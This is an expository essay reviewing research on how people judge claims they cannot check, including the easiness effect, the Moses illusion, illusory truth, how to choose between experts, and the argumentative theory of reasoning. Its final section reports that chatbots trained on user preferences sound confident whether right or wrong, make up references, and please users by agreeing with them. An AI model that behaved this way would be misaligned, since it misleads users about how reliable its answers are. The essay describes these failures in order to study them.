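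In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues found the same "easiness effect" with real articles. Readers of popular articles agreed more with the claims than readers of articles written for experts. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the popular articles' readers admitted they weren't fully confident in their understanding, but were still less likely to say they needed an expert.

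This seems to conflict with Eriksson's finding that a meaningless equation made research look better. But Eriksson added one sentence to an abstract that people could otherwise follow, whereas Scharrer's difficult texts were hard to follow throughout. Eriksson also asked about the quality of the research rather than the truth of a claim. Looking scientific may help a text as long as readers still understand most of it.

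Some of the added confidence is justified. Someone who understands the argument about the pin can check whether its conclusion follows, which he couldn't do if it were full of jargon. But understanding it doesn't help him judge whether copper expands less than steel. Scharrer's experiments measured people's agreement and confidence, not how often they caught false claims. Novices would probably have caught few in either version, but the easy one made them less aware of their limits.

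Warnings help only a little. When Scharrer and colleagues told readers that a topic was complex or controversial, the effect shrank but did not disappear. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025) extends the research to video. Its 179 participants watched animated summaries of four studies. Those who saw plain-language summaries found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them than those who saw the scientific abstracts. Some participants first watched a video intended to counteract the bias, but it made no difference. Extra trust in a plain summary does no harm if the summary is accurate, and may help people use good research. Losing the urge to check is more worrying, because a novice can't tell which summaries are accurate.

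### Knowing better and missing it anyway

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the ark was Noah's. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people four questions like this, after warning them that some might be faulty. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that people gave the tempting wrong answer 52 percent of the time. People missed the error only when the substitute resembled the original, and nobody accepted that Nixon took the animals.

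Erickson and Mattson also turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked people whether the statements were true. The error rate fell to 27 percent. Moving Moses to the front probably drew attention to him. But Buttner (2002) notes that the questions had appeared on a screen for five seconds each, while the statements were in a booklet, so people may also have had more time to read them.

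People might notice the mistake and politely overlook it. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some participants to ignore small errors and others to object to them. If people always noticed the error, objecting should have been easier, because it doesn't require the further step of ignoring the error, but participants found it harder.

Speckmann and Unkelbach made objecting easier still by offering "This question can't be answered in this form" among the possible answers to each question. Half of their 40 questions were faulty. In an experiment with 200 Americans, participants gave the tempting answer to 54 percent of the faulty ones. The researchers later asked for the key facts directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. The error rate was still 52 percent on faulty questions whose key fact the participant correctly supplied, so ignorance explains hardly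 any of these mistakes.

Carelessness doesn't explain many of these mistakes either. In another experiment, some of the 315 students gained 30 cents for each right answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. On average, they gave the tempting answer to 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions, while students whose pay didn't depend on their answers did so on 9.6. The money did not reliably increase the number of right answers.

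The usual explanation is that people only roughly compare a sentence with what they remember. Moses, a biblical figure with a story about water, is close enough to Noah for the question to seem familiar. The questions also take the mistake for granted while asking about something else, as an argument can. If a colleague asks how hot the plate can get before the pin works loose, "since copper expands less", even the engineer might start calculating. She is probably less likely to be fooled than most people, though, because Speckmann and Unkelbach cite evidence that expertise reduces the illusion, as does making the text harder to process.

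### Repeated falsehoods

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants rate how interesting some statements are, then judge whether those statements and some new ones are true. Researchers had long assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition also made people more likely to accept falsehoods that contradicted what they knew.

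This could happen in two ways. A person might search her memory first and go by familiarity only if she finds nothing, or familiarity might lead her to answer "true" before she searches. Let *K* be the probability that she retrieves the fact that shows a statement is false, *F* the probability that familiarity settles the answer when it gets the chance, and *G* the probability that she guesses "true" when neither helps. The probability that she calls a false statement true is

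(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*] if knowledge comes first

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G* if familiarity comes first.

Suppose that *G* is 0.5 and that repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2. This is how often she would accept a falsehood:

| Chance of retrieving the fact | New statement | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, familiarity first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 42% | 48% |
| 90% | 5% | 6% | 24% |

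The order matters much more when her knowledge is secure. Fazio and colleagues concluded that familiarity comes first, because that model fitted their results better. Shechter and Klauer (2025) dispute this in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. They point out that some falsehoods in the 2015 study counted as "known" if only 60 percent of people in a preliminary test got them right. Fazio and colleagues also tested each participant's knowledge, but they showed the true and false versions of a statement together. Choosing between two versions is easier than spotting the false one when it appears alone.

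Shechter and Klauer revised the knowledge-first model, partly to allow for people finding it harder to recall a fact that refutes a statement than one that confirms it. The two models then fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. To distinguish between the models, Shechter and Klauer showed 198 people true statements, plausible falsehoods and absurd ones. Repetition increased acceptance of absurd falsehoods by about a sixth of a standard deviation, compared with a quarter for plausible falsehoods and over a third for true statements. Only the knowledge-first model fitted these results.

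The results of their second experiment were less clear. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg saw either an irrelevant sentence or a helpful one, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not" before a claim that helicopters are aeroplanes without engines. The helpful sentences made the students much better at telling true from false but did not change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model fit the results better than its rival, but its predictions still differed from them by more than chance would explain. At best, secure knowledge weakens the effect of repetition without removing it. Much of what people know is less secure, and the two models are hard to tell apart for that kind of knowledge.

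People are better protected against falsehoods if they use their knowledge early. The Psychologist describes experiments in which judging a statement's accuracy on first reading reduced the later effect of repetition, but only if people knew the relevant fact. It did not help with obscure falsehoods, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president.

### Fast rejection

Gilbert had found that interrupting people made them remember false sentences as true, but his sentences used made-up Hopi words that participants could know nothing about. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, repeated his experiment on 36 students with statements about the real world. Some of the false statements were obviously false, such as "Soft soap is edible", while others left most people unsure, such as "Tooth paste contains sulfur". Interruption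 reduced correct answers on the uncertain falsehoods from 55 to 45 percent, much as Gilbert would expect. On the obvious ones, correct answers fell only from 83 to 79 percent, which could be chance, although with so few students a small effect is possible.

In another of their experiments, 32 students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a particular word was spelled correctly. They had no reason to consider whether the sentences were true. But when the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to say so if it made the sentence false and 744 if it made it true. Richter and colleagues conclude that the students had automatically begun to reject the false sentence, which interfered with answering "yes". Surprise alone should have delayed "yes" and "no" answers equally, but when the word was misspelled and the right answer was "no", false sentences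 slowed the students by only 46 milliseconds.

People can notice that soap isn't edible while thinking about spelling, yet fail to notice that Noah, not Moses, took the animals on the ark, even when they are trying to answer correctly. The idea of edible soap resembles nothing most people remember, whereas "Moses" is close to the right answer. Listeners need only a rough knowledge of the subject to reject a gross falsehood, but to catch an error that is almost correct, they have to recall the exact fact at the right moment.

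### Checking against false beliefs

Richter and colleagues counted sentences as obvious if people agreed on them and felt sure about them, and those people happened to be right. Someone equally sure that softer metals expand less would presumably reject the truth about copper just as fast, and it would feel the same to him as catching a real mistake.

In a 2021 experiment, Scharrer and colleagues gave 43 students who were convinced that humans are the main cause of climate change short texts supporting claims that either fitted or contradicted this belief. Easy wording affected the students' judgments only when the claim fitted their belief. Scharrer and colleagues think that contradictory claims reminded the students how little they knew about the subject, as difficult wording does.

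If that is right, people with a false belief are most at risk from a clear text that agrees with them, because nothing in it makes them hesitate. A text that contradicts them might make them want to ask an expert. But the study was small and its participants' belief was well founded, and people with false beliefs may react differently to a correction.

### Choosing between experts

Someone who can't judge a claim can try to judge the speaker instead. In *When does source information help?* (2020), people were more likely to accept statements from competent sources, and the source mattered much more when they were unsure whether a statement was true than when they knew. It is sensible to rely on the source more when unsure, but a novice still has to work out who is competent, which is hard when two experts disagree.

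The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice could use. Suppose two engineers disagree about the copper pin. A novice listening to them argue can't check their premises, but he may notice that one answers every objection while the other changes the subject. However, a quick and fluent answer may show only that someone is good at debating.

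He can also find out whether other engineers agree. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they reached it. If an engineer is right about such questions 80 percent of the time, and the novice has no other evidence, he should be 80 percent sure that she is right this time. If a second engineer, equally reliable, reaches the same view independently, he should be 94 percent sure. A loyal student who agrees with everything she says adds nothing. Someone who would agree with her 90 percent of the time when she is right, and 60 percent when she is wrong, raises the figure to

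(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86.

Experts who learned from each other can still provide useful support for an opinion, as long as they are more likely to agree with a true opinion than a false one. Novices rarely know enough about a profession to estimate whether its members meet this condition.

The novice can also consider the engineers' qualifications and the opinions of people who know their work. But these are only as reliable as the people who gave them, whom he can't assess either, and both engineers may have excellent degrees. He might then ask what each stands to gain. An engineer who sells replacement pins has a reason to predict that this one will fail, but she could still be right. Sometimes both sides stand to gain, or a whole profession shares a bias that outsiders can't see.

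Goldman is most hopeful about track records. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted one correctly, and anyone can heat the plate and see what happens to the pin. But many expert claims have no result that a novice can observe, or none until long after he has to decide. Track records can also mislead when the subject changes, since an engineer with a good record on bridges may know little about pins.

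### Passing on a reason to trust

In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, Mercier and colleagues (2019) tested how people use others' track records and whether they tell anyone about them. About 600 people in the United States and Japan judged which line was longer in each of ten pairs of squiggly lines. After each answer, they saw what earlier participants had supposedly chosen, could change their minds, and then learned the right answer. Some saw answers from one person who was always right, some from a group whose majority was always right, and some from a person who was right whenever he was confident.

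The tenth pair was misleading, and 78 percent of the Americans and 87 percent of the Japanese got it wrong at first. Most switched once they saw the better answer, except for the Japanese participants who saw the confident person. Those participants seem to have ignored the person's confidence throughout.

Before learning whether they were right, participants wrote an argument to persuade someone else, with a bonus to encourage them to do it well. The length of a squiggle is harder to demonstrate in words than the answer to a logic puzzle, so the obvious argument was that a reliable source had chosen this line. Among those who had switched, the only group in which a majority gave this reason was the Americans who had seen the consensus (57 percent). Some of the others (24 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Japan) described features of the lines, although looking at the lines had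 led them to the wrong answer. In one of Claidière and colleagues' experiments, people who had accepted the answer to a logic problem on authority never mentioned this when they tried to convince others, and made up bad arguments instead.

They may have wanted credit for working out the answer. But good reports of a track record were also less persuasive than seeing it. In a second experiment, about 600 new participants read a clear description of the source's record, which the researchers had written but presented as another participant's argument. Outside the confidence condition, the odds of switching were an estimated 65 percent lower than in the first experiment in the United States, and 92 percent lower in Japan. If 80 percent of people would switch after seeing the record themselves, these reductions would mean that 58 percent would switch after reading the description in the United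 States, and 24 percent in Japan.

This need not be a mistake. Someone who has watched nine correct answers knows that they were correct, while a reader has to take a stranger's word for it. Mercier and colleagues tried to reassure readers by saying that the writer would earn a bonus if the reader got the answer right, but they accept that some readers may have remained suspicious. The readers also could not ask questions. Talking may not help much, though. Mercier and colleagues mention preliminary results from an experiment in Ecuador, where people spoke to each other and still seldom cited the source's record.

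People who defend vaccination may do something similar. Mercier and colleagues cite research on an internet forum where supporters mostly argued from personal experience, although they had presumably accepted vaccines because they trusted doctors.

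## Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

Reasoning leaves no fossils, so Mercier and Sperber infer its function from how it works today. According to their argumentative theory, it is normal for people to defend a belief with reasons that had no part in forming it.

### From features to function

Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, explain that they rely on the fit between the structure of reasoning and its supposed function, rather than on genetic data or differences in reproductive success. In outline, they argue:

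1. A function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted.
2. Natural selection tends to give a mechanism features that serve its function well, so those features are evidence of its function.
3. When people produce arguments, they favour their own side and settle for weak reasons. When they evaluate other people's arguments, they are demanding and fairly objective. They reason poorly alone and much better with people who disagree.
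4. These features suit the exchange of arguments.
5. They suit other proposed functions less well, and they are not by-products of something else.
6. So the main function of reasoning is probably to produce and evaluate arguments.

The main rival, which Mercier calls the classical view, is that reasoning evolved to improve people's own beliefs and decisions. The two views disagree about only some of the features:

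| Feature | If reasoning evolved for arguing | If it evolved to improve one's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| People mostly find reasons for their own side | Expected | Not expected |
| People accept their own weak reasons | Expected | Not expected |
| People judge others' arguments carefully | Expected | Expected |
| People reason well in groups that disagree | Expected | Possible |
| People reason badly alone | Expected | Not expected |

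Mercier (2012) points out in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* that groups' success is weak evidence against the classical view, which never predicted that groups would do badly. He therefore emphasises how people fail when they reason alone. He and Sperber dwell on bad decisions for the same reason, although Mercier thinks that decisions people can justify are usually good.

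In *Is my side* (2017), in Big Issue North, Mercier compares reasoning, as the classical view understands it, to a square wheel. Evolved mechanisms are imperfect, so an occasional failure would prove little, but a flaw that interferes so regularly with a supposed function suggests that the mechanism has a different function.

Jonathan Evans and David Over proposed that conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future. Mercier and Sperber object that this describes learning in general. They think a claim about the function of reasoning should predict details of how it works, and they offer such predictions about the mistakes people make when they choose an option because it is easy to justify, like the beer that looks like a bargain beside a worse one. These mistakes should be more common when people have to justify their choice, rarer when they are distracted, and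 absent in other animals. The last prediction is doubtful, because Sharoni Shafir and colleagues reported in 2002 that adding a third option could change which of two others honeybees and gray jays preferred. Something simpler than reasoning can evidently produce a similar effect, though reasoning may strengthen it in humans.

### The evidence on myside bias

In *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, Dogramaci (2020) describes myside bias as the finding Mercier and Sperber rely on most. They have to show that people neglect the other side because of how reasoning works, not because they can't think of objections.

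Some experiments suggest that people can find objections when they want to. *Mercier and Sperber's Argumentative Theory of Reasoning* (Santibáñez Yáñez, 2012) quotes Sperber and Mercier's summary of three of these experiments. In one, people were much more likely to look for evidence against a hypothesis when someone else had proposed it. In another, a majority solved the Wason selection task when they disagreed with the rule they were testing, although few people solve the standard version alone. In the third, people looked for counterexamples to a syllogism only when they thought its conclusion was false. The third result fits poorly with the think-aloud study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, whose students went back to the premises about equally often whether or not they believed the conclusion.

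Intelligent people show hardly any less myside bias than others, which suggests that the bias does not come from a lack of mental ability. David Perkins and colleagues found in 1991 that people with higher IQs thought of more reasons for their own side of a public issue, but not for the other side. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed later research in 2013 and found very little relation between intelligence and the size of the bias.

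The argumentative theory would predict a weak link between intelligence and the bias, since a clever person should simply be better at defending her view. But a weak link also fits the idea that the bias depends on how strongly people hold a belief, or on thinking habits that intelligence tests don't measure. It is therefore evidence against lack of ability as the explanation, but gives little support to the argumentative theory over the other explanations.

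Stanovich and colleagues' review also raises a problem for the theory, because they count biased *evaluation* of evidence as myside bias, while the theory requires people to evaluate opposing arguments fairly. Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that this claim is controversial, and that evidence of a deep bias against reasons that challenge people's views would count against their theory.

Santibáñez Yáñez raises a similar difficulty about speakers who cling to their views after hearing the audience's answer. Mercier replies that people who refuse to change their minds often reject the argument without weighing it, because they want to look consistent or avoid a reputation for being wrong. This is plausible for a politician speaking in public. But if every refusal of a good argument is attributed to something other than reasoning, no amount of stubbornness could show that reasoning itself is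 unfair. Experimenters could make the claim easier to test by letting people change their minds in private, where their reputation is not at stake.

### Is the bias confined to reasoning?

In *Hugo Mercier on Argumentative Theory* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2017), Mercier maintains that myside bias is specific to reason. If it occurred throughout the mind, it could be a by-product of how minds process information, which would cast doubt on premise 5. He and Sperber concede that finding the bias throughout the mind would weaken their case.

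The argumentative theory predicts that confirmation bias occurs only in reasoning. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation Bias Without Rhyme or Reason*, call this one of the theory's most central predictions and argue that it is false, because the bias also occurs outside reasoning. Bharath Talluri and colleagues found such a bias in a perception experiment published in 2018. People watched a cloud of moving dots and judged which side of a reference line it was heading towards. They then saw a second cloud and estimated the average direction of the two, giving more weight to the second cloud when it agreed with their first judgment. It is hard to see how a need to win arguments could explain this.

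Mercier and Sperber could answer that giving extra weight to some dots is different from looking for reasons, and that the two biases may have separate causes. They already make a similar distinction between biased reasoning and trusting one's memory. But if the two biases have the same cause, myside bias is no longer good evidence that reasoning evolved for arguing.

Michel and Peters also consider why such a bias might not be harmful. Someone who abandons a judgment at every sign that it might be wrong may do worse than someone who keeps it a little too long. This possibility is a problem for the theory even if myside bias in reasoning has its own cause, because the comparison with a square wheel works only if the bias is bad for someone reasoning alone.

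A different objection, from Mascarenhas (2019) in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, is that many of the errors people make on puzzles come from intuition, before they have considered any reasons. One example is the answer "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem. In another well-known problem, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of a woman called Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. About 85 percent choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how typical Linda seems instead of how probable each option is. On this account, people make the mistake without considering reasons, so it is not evidence about the function of reasoning.

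Mascarenhas thinks that Mercier and Sperber are right about reasoning in their narrow sense, but that intuitive inference could still have evolved to help individuals make good decisions. Mercier and Sperber agree that their theory does not cover intuitive inference. They were attacking the idea that System 2 exists to correct intuitive mistakes, so their argument depends on people keeping the wrong answer, not on how they first came to it.

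### Does it pay to spread one's own beliefs?

Dogramaci, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, disputes premise 4, the claim that myside bias suits arguing. He agrees that a speaker can gain by making listeners believe whatever serves her interests. But he argues that myside bias helps her defend what she already believes, which may not serve her interests. If she persuades people of her views about where to find food, they may help her gather it, or they may leave her with less.

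He considers what the speaker knows, using the chance of rain tomorrow as an example. If she and the listener have the same evidence but disagree, she is as likely as the listener to have misjudged it, so on average she gains nothing by persuading him. If she knows she has better evidence, she can share it and doesn't need a biased argument. If she has better evidence without realising it, pressing her view might help, but under the same policy she would press just as hard when her evidence is worse.

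After reading a draft of the paper, Mercier suggested that two people who disagree do best if each starts by assuming they are right and lets their listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Dogramaci asks why this should be more efficient than each becoming less sure as soon as they discover the disagreement.

One possible answer is that people often argue about what to do together. A hunter who believes the deer are by the river will plan to go there and will want companions who believe it too, so his beliefs do indicate what he wants others to believe. But if the deer are somewhere else, he gains nothing by persuading his companions. His need for companions explains why he defends his belief, but not why he would be bad at noticing reasons against it.

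Mercier and Sperber also argue that the bias divides the work of finding arguments. In an example from their book, two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to choose a design for a bridge. Ella favours a suspension bridge and Dick a cantilever. Each could investigate every advantage and disadvantage of both designs, or build a case for one design and then listen to the other's case. Suppose there are ten points, five in favour of each design. If both engineers look for everything, they have to find twenty points between them, half of which are duplicates. If each looks only for points in favour of one design, they have to find ten, and both still hear all ten.

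Dogramaci doubts that this is typical. Bridges are unusually difficult, whereas the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and when people miss them, it is usually because of myside bias. He thinks the argument works better for mathematics, where someone trying to prove a conjecture and someone trying to refute it may discover different useful results. But few other kinds of reasoning involve such long chains of steps.

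The engineers could get the same saving by tossing a coin to decide who defends which design. Myside bias divides the work without any planning, but only when people disagree. If both engineers prefer the suspension bridge, they will look for the same five points and neither will look for the other five. Two engineers chosen at random will agree half the time if engineers are evenly split between the designs, and 82 percent of the time if they are split nine to one. With a nine-to-one split, a group of five will be unanimous 59 percent of the time. So the division of labour tends to fail when most people already share an opinion.

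Dutilh Novaes (2018), in *The enduring enigma of reason*, disputes both the claim that myside bias is an adaptation and the claim that reasoning must have evolved through its benefits to individuals rather than groups. If the bias helped a group, but each member would do better by weighing both sides, natural selection among individuals would tend to remove it. Competition between groups might preserve it, though many biologists think such competition is usually a weaker force. Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning serves the social interests of individuals, so they need the benefit to the speaker that Dogramaci cannot find.

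In *When reasoning is persuasive but wrong*, Sternberg (2011) objects that persuasive but false reasoning can be fatal to the reasoner, and even to the species. A man who talks his companions into crossing thin ice may drown with them. Mercier and Sperber (2011) stress in *Argumentation*, their response to commentators, that reasoning is for evaluating arguments as well as convincing people. Companions who evaluate the man's argument properly will stay off the ice and may save him too.

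An adaptation can also spread if it helps on average, even if it kills some of the individuals that have it. Sternberg's objection is therefore not decisive, but it shows how much the theory depends on good listeners. Such listeners can't protect a man who convinces himself that the ice is safe and crosses it alone, or one whose companions already share his mistake.

### Other possible functions

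Premise 5 also requires that no other function explain the features of reasoning as well as arguing does. In their commentary on Mercier and Sperber's 2011 article, the philosophers Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran propose an alternative. They draw on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky and suggest that reasoning is an internal version of public discussion, with the structure of a dialogue, but that its main function is to help people reach new conclusions.

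They think this fits the success of groups better. If reasoning were for persuasion, discussion should make people better at defending their views, whereas in successful groups people change their minds. But they acknowledge that some forms of confirmation bias fit Mercier and Sperber's theory better, because someone trying to reach a sound conclusion has no good reason to prefer evidence for the hypothesis she is inclined to believe.

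Mercier and Sperber can attribute the success of groups to listeners, who gain by accepting good arguments. But the deliberative view also expects people to evaluate arguments well, so the evidence favouring the argumentative theory is again the bias in how people produce arguments.

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran also question whether choices based on reasons are as bad as Mercier and Sperber think. In an evolutionary setting, someone who overcame her disgust at the cockroach-shaped chocolate and took the larger portion of food would have done better.

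Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument, but thinks that, if so, people later came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. Biologists call this kind of change exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they were used for flight.

Mercier and Sperber's definition allows for this, since a function can explain why a trait persisted as well as why it first appeared. If reasoning persisted partly because it helped people plan, planning is one of its functions. Mercier and Sperber claim only that argument is the main one, so they disagree with Evans about how much solitary thought has shaped reasoning. Myside bias suggests that solitary thought has not shaped reasoning much, unless the bias harms solitary thinkers less than Mercier and Sperber suppose.

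Santibáñez Yáñez also mentions exaptation, but suggests that reasoning may instead have evolved because accurate beliefs serve an individual's selfish interests, which would make it useful to consider objections. He adds that Bayesian research portrays people as fairly rational reasoners. Mercier replies that this research is mostly about how people *evaluate* arguments, which his theory also predicts they do accurately. If the goal of producing an argument is to convince someone, even a perfectly rational speaker would favour her own side. That reconciles the bias with the Bayesian results, but it assumes that the goal is to convince people, which is the point in dispute.

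Dogramaci asks why evolution would have left people so bad at reasoning alone, when early humans must have had many chances to benefit from doing it well. He contrasts reasoning with human eyesight, which detects only a narrow band of light, partly because eyes first evolved in water, where that band travels best. Biologists know that our ancestors left the water, but nobody has shown that humans once lived in a setting where reasoning was useful only in company. Mercier and Sperber could answer that intuition was good enough for most solitary problems, such as following an animal's tracks, but they would then have to show that better solitary reasoning would have added little.

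In *The Evolved Apprentice* (2012), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that deception was a smaller threat to ancestral foragers than Sperber supposes, because they shared much of their information openly with people whose interests overlapped with theirs. This weakens the case that early speakers needed arguments to overcome distrust. But people who trust each other's honesty can still doubt each other's judgment, and arguments can help with that too.

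### Evolution or culture?

Premise 2 assumes that if the features of reasoning suit argument, natural selection probably made them that way. But culture could also have made them suit argument. Dutilh Novaes doubts that reason is a module (a specialised mental mechanism) and considers an alternative, that social and cultural environments shape how people produce and evaluate arguments.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends a broader theory of this kind in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people acquire distinctively human abilities such as imitation and mindreading largely through cultural learning, much as they learn to read. No gene evolved for reading, yet with practice people read quickly and automatically. If reasoning developed in the same way, it might suit argument because earlier generations passed on whatever worked in their disputes.

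Mercier and Sperber responded to a related argument from Cathal O'Madagain, who thinks they underestimate cultural transmission. He points out that mathematicians build on their predecessors' work, and that children learn from adults to reject some bad arguments. When a child wants to do something because all her friends are doing it, for example, a parent may ask whether she would follow them off a bridge.

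Mercier and Sperber reply that a student can understand a new proof only if each step already makes sense to her. She learns which steps to combine and in what order, rather than a new way to recognize that one thing follows from another. They also doubt that children need explicit teaching to evaluate arguments. In many societies adults seldom give children reasons for their requests, yet an experiment suggests that young Maya children can tell some strong arguments from weak ones.

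Other experiments found the same ability in children as young as two. Mercier and Sperber concede that these children may treat a reason as a separate piece of information, without noticing that it supports the conclusion. They also accept that children need a lot of feedback to produce good arguments. A child learns, for example, that "because I want it" is a poor argument for taking something from her brother or sister.

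The Maya results count against the idea that children depend on parents who explain themselves, but they don't rule out cultural learning, since children can also overhear adults arguing. Mercier and Sperber leave open how far culture modifies reasoning. Even if Heyes's approach is right about reasoning, reasoning could still have spread because it is useful in argument. The argumentative theory would then be right about the purpose of reasoning but wrong that natural selection produced it.

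### Reasons as justifications

In *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber add that people give reasons to justify themselves. *Three Questions About the Social Function of Reason* (Prochownik, 2019) explains that by justifying their views and actions, people present themselves as reliable partners and let others know what to expect of them. Mercier and Sperber think that people choose these reasons mainly for their value as justifications, and that the reasons often have little to do with what caused the behaviour. The students who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected are an example.

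Dogramaci cannot see how made-up reasons would help anyone decide whom to trust. He compares the claim that reasons manage a person's reputation to the claim that people sleep to rest. Neither explains why the effect was useful enough to evolve.

A partial answer is that even a false reason can commit a speaker to something, and Mercier and Sperber mention expressing commitments as one use of reasons. Suppose Rosa refuses to lend Karl her ladder and tells him it is because he damaged the last one he borrowed. Her real motive may be that she dislikes him. But she has implied that she would lend it to a careful neighbour, and if she later refuses one, people may call her a hypocrite. Her reason is therefore a better guide to how she will treat others than to why she refused Karl. This works only if people remember the reasons she gives and hold her to them.

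Prochownik suggests that reasons could also help people recognise allies. A religious community, for example, might judge whether a newcomer is sincere by asking why he takes part in its rituals. Mercier and Sperber agree that people use reasons this way, but people also use plain opinions and political or religious symbols to recognise allies, so they doubt that this use influenced how reasoning evolved. A similar objection applies to their own proposal. People can also protect their reputations with apologies and promises, so Mercier and Sperber need to show that justification shaped reasoning in particular.

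Mercier and Sperber also see no sharp line between a justification and an argument, since the same reason can serve as either. This makes it hard to test the two functions separately. They could already explain one-sided reasoning in private as preparation for a debate. They can now also explain it as self-justification, which makes the theory even harder to disprove.

### If the evolutionary claim is false

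The experimental findings hold regardless of how reasoning evolved. People are more critical of their own arguments when they mistake them for someone else's, and discussion helps groups solve logic problems. In the Cardiff dialogues, people responded to the strength of evidence. Myside bias has little to do with intelligence. There were also failures, including pairs who talked each other into wrong answers about geography.

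The evolutionary claim matters more for cases nobody has tested. It gives a reason to expect the same pattern in every culture and to expect people generally to benefit from listening to arguments. Without it, success on the bat-and-ball problem would be much weaker evidence that people can judge an argument about pensions, or one from a speaker unlike any their ancestors met.

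## What do listeners lose when the arguer is a machine?

When people can't check a claim, they can still judge the person who makes it. They have much less evidence for judging a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce likely continuations.

| Cue | With a human speaker | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | Listeners can often guess what she stands to gain | The model gains nothing, but the company or campaign behind it may |
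| Track record | Listeners remember it or ask others | Users can judge it only if they learn the right answers |
| Confidence | She loses trust if she is sure and wrong | The model loses nothing |
| Blame | She can lose friends, a job or a lawsuit | Users can blame only the people behind the model |

### A trustworthy manner without the costs

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that people are still vigilant when they use a chatbot, but that the cues they rely on are no longer very informative. He accepts Mercier's view that people are hard to deceive, but only for human speakers, who risk their reputations when they sound sure. Developers train language models partly on which answers people prefer, and people like fluent, confident answers, so the models learn to sound fluent and confident whether or not they are correct.

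As a hypothetical example, suppose people sound confident 80 percent of the time when they are right and 40 percent when they are wrong. A listener who is 70 percent sure of a claim should become 82 percent sure when the speaker sounds confident. If a model sounds confident 95 percent of the time whether it is right or wrong, its confidence is no evidence for the claim, and she should stay at 70 percent. If she reacts to the model as she would to a person, she will be too sure of the claim.

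Listeners can also ask a person where she heard something, but a model's answer draws on more sources than anyone could name. Some chatbots add references, but a made-up reference looks just like a real one, so listeners have to check those too. Kubsch cites a study in which a leading model drafted research proposals without consulting the literature and made up 44.5 percent of the references.

Kubsch thinks people who can't judge a chatbot's answer imagine a speaker behind it, based on its tone and their idea of how experts sound. Someone who associates science with technical terms will imagine an expert, while someone whose community was harmed by scientists may imagine a speaker they distrust, so both are judging a person who doesn't exist.

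Most of this is argument, though experiments support some claims, such as that people form impressions from a speaker's manner within moments and that they prefer chatbots that agree with them. Kubsch acknowledges that nobody has measured how readily people act on their doubts when a machine is confidently wrong. He suggests a test, predicting that when readers can't assess a claim themselves, well-calibrated readers will look elsewhere or suspend judgment, while others will decide by how expert the answer sounds.

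### Plausibility in place of judgment

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models have no beliefs and only continue text in likely ways. They list seven differences from human judgment, including that models have no experience of the world, no goals of their own and no sense of when they might be wrong. A search engine returns several documents and leaves the user to compare them, but a chatbot gives one finished answer. They use the word "Epistemia" for when an answer's plausibility takes the place of evaluating it.

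For Kubsch, the harm is that listeners evaluate what they read using poor cues and so accept errors. Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry that listeners may not evaluate it at all, which they consider harmful even if every answer is true. No experiment could settle whether they are right about this, because it depends on what knowing something involves. An experiment could show whether people scrutinise chatbot answers less than search results, but their essay reports no new data. Their claim that models cannot monitor their own uncertainty is also testable, and existing measurements count against it.

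### Confidence and length

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally don't see these probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues recorded them for three models from OpenAI and Google. They then showed the models' answers and explanations to 301 people in the United States, who estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

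Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People who read the models' normal explanations favored the right one only 59 or 60 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

The models therefore contained a useful signal of when they were likely to be wrong, but their wording did not convey it. This probability matters to a listener because it predicts errors, even if, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply, it is not the same as knowing one's limits.

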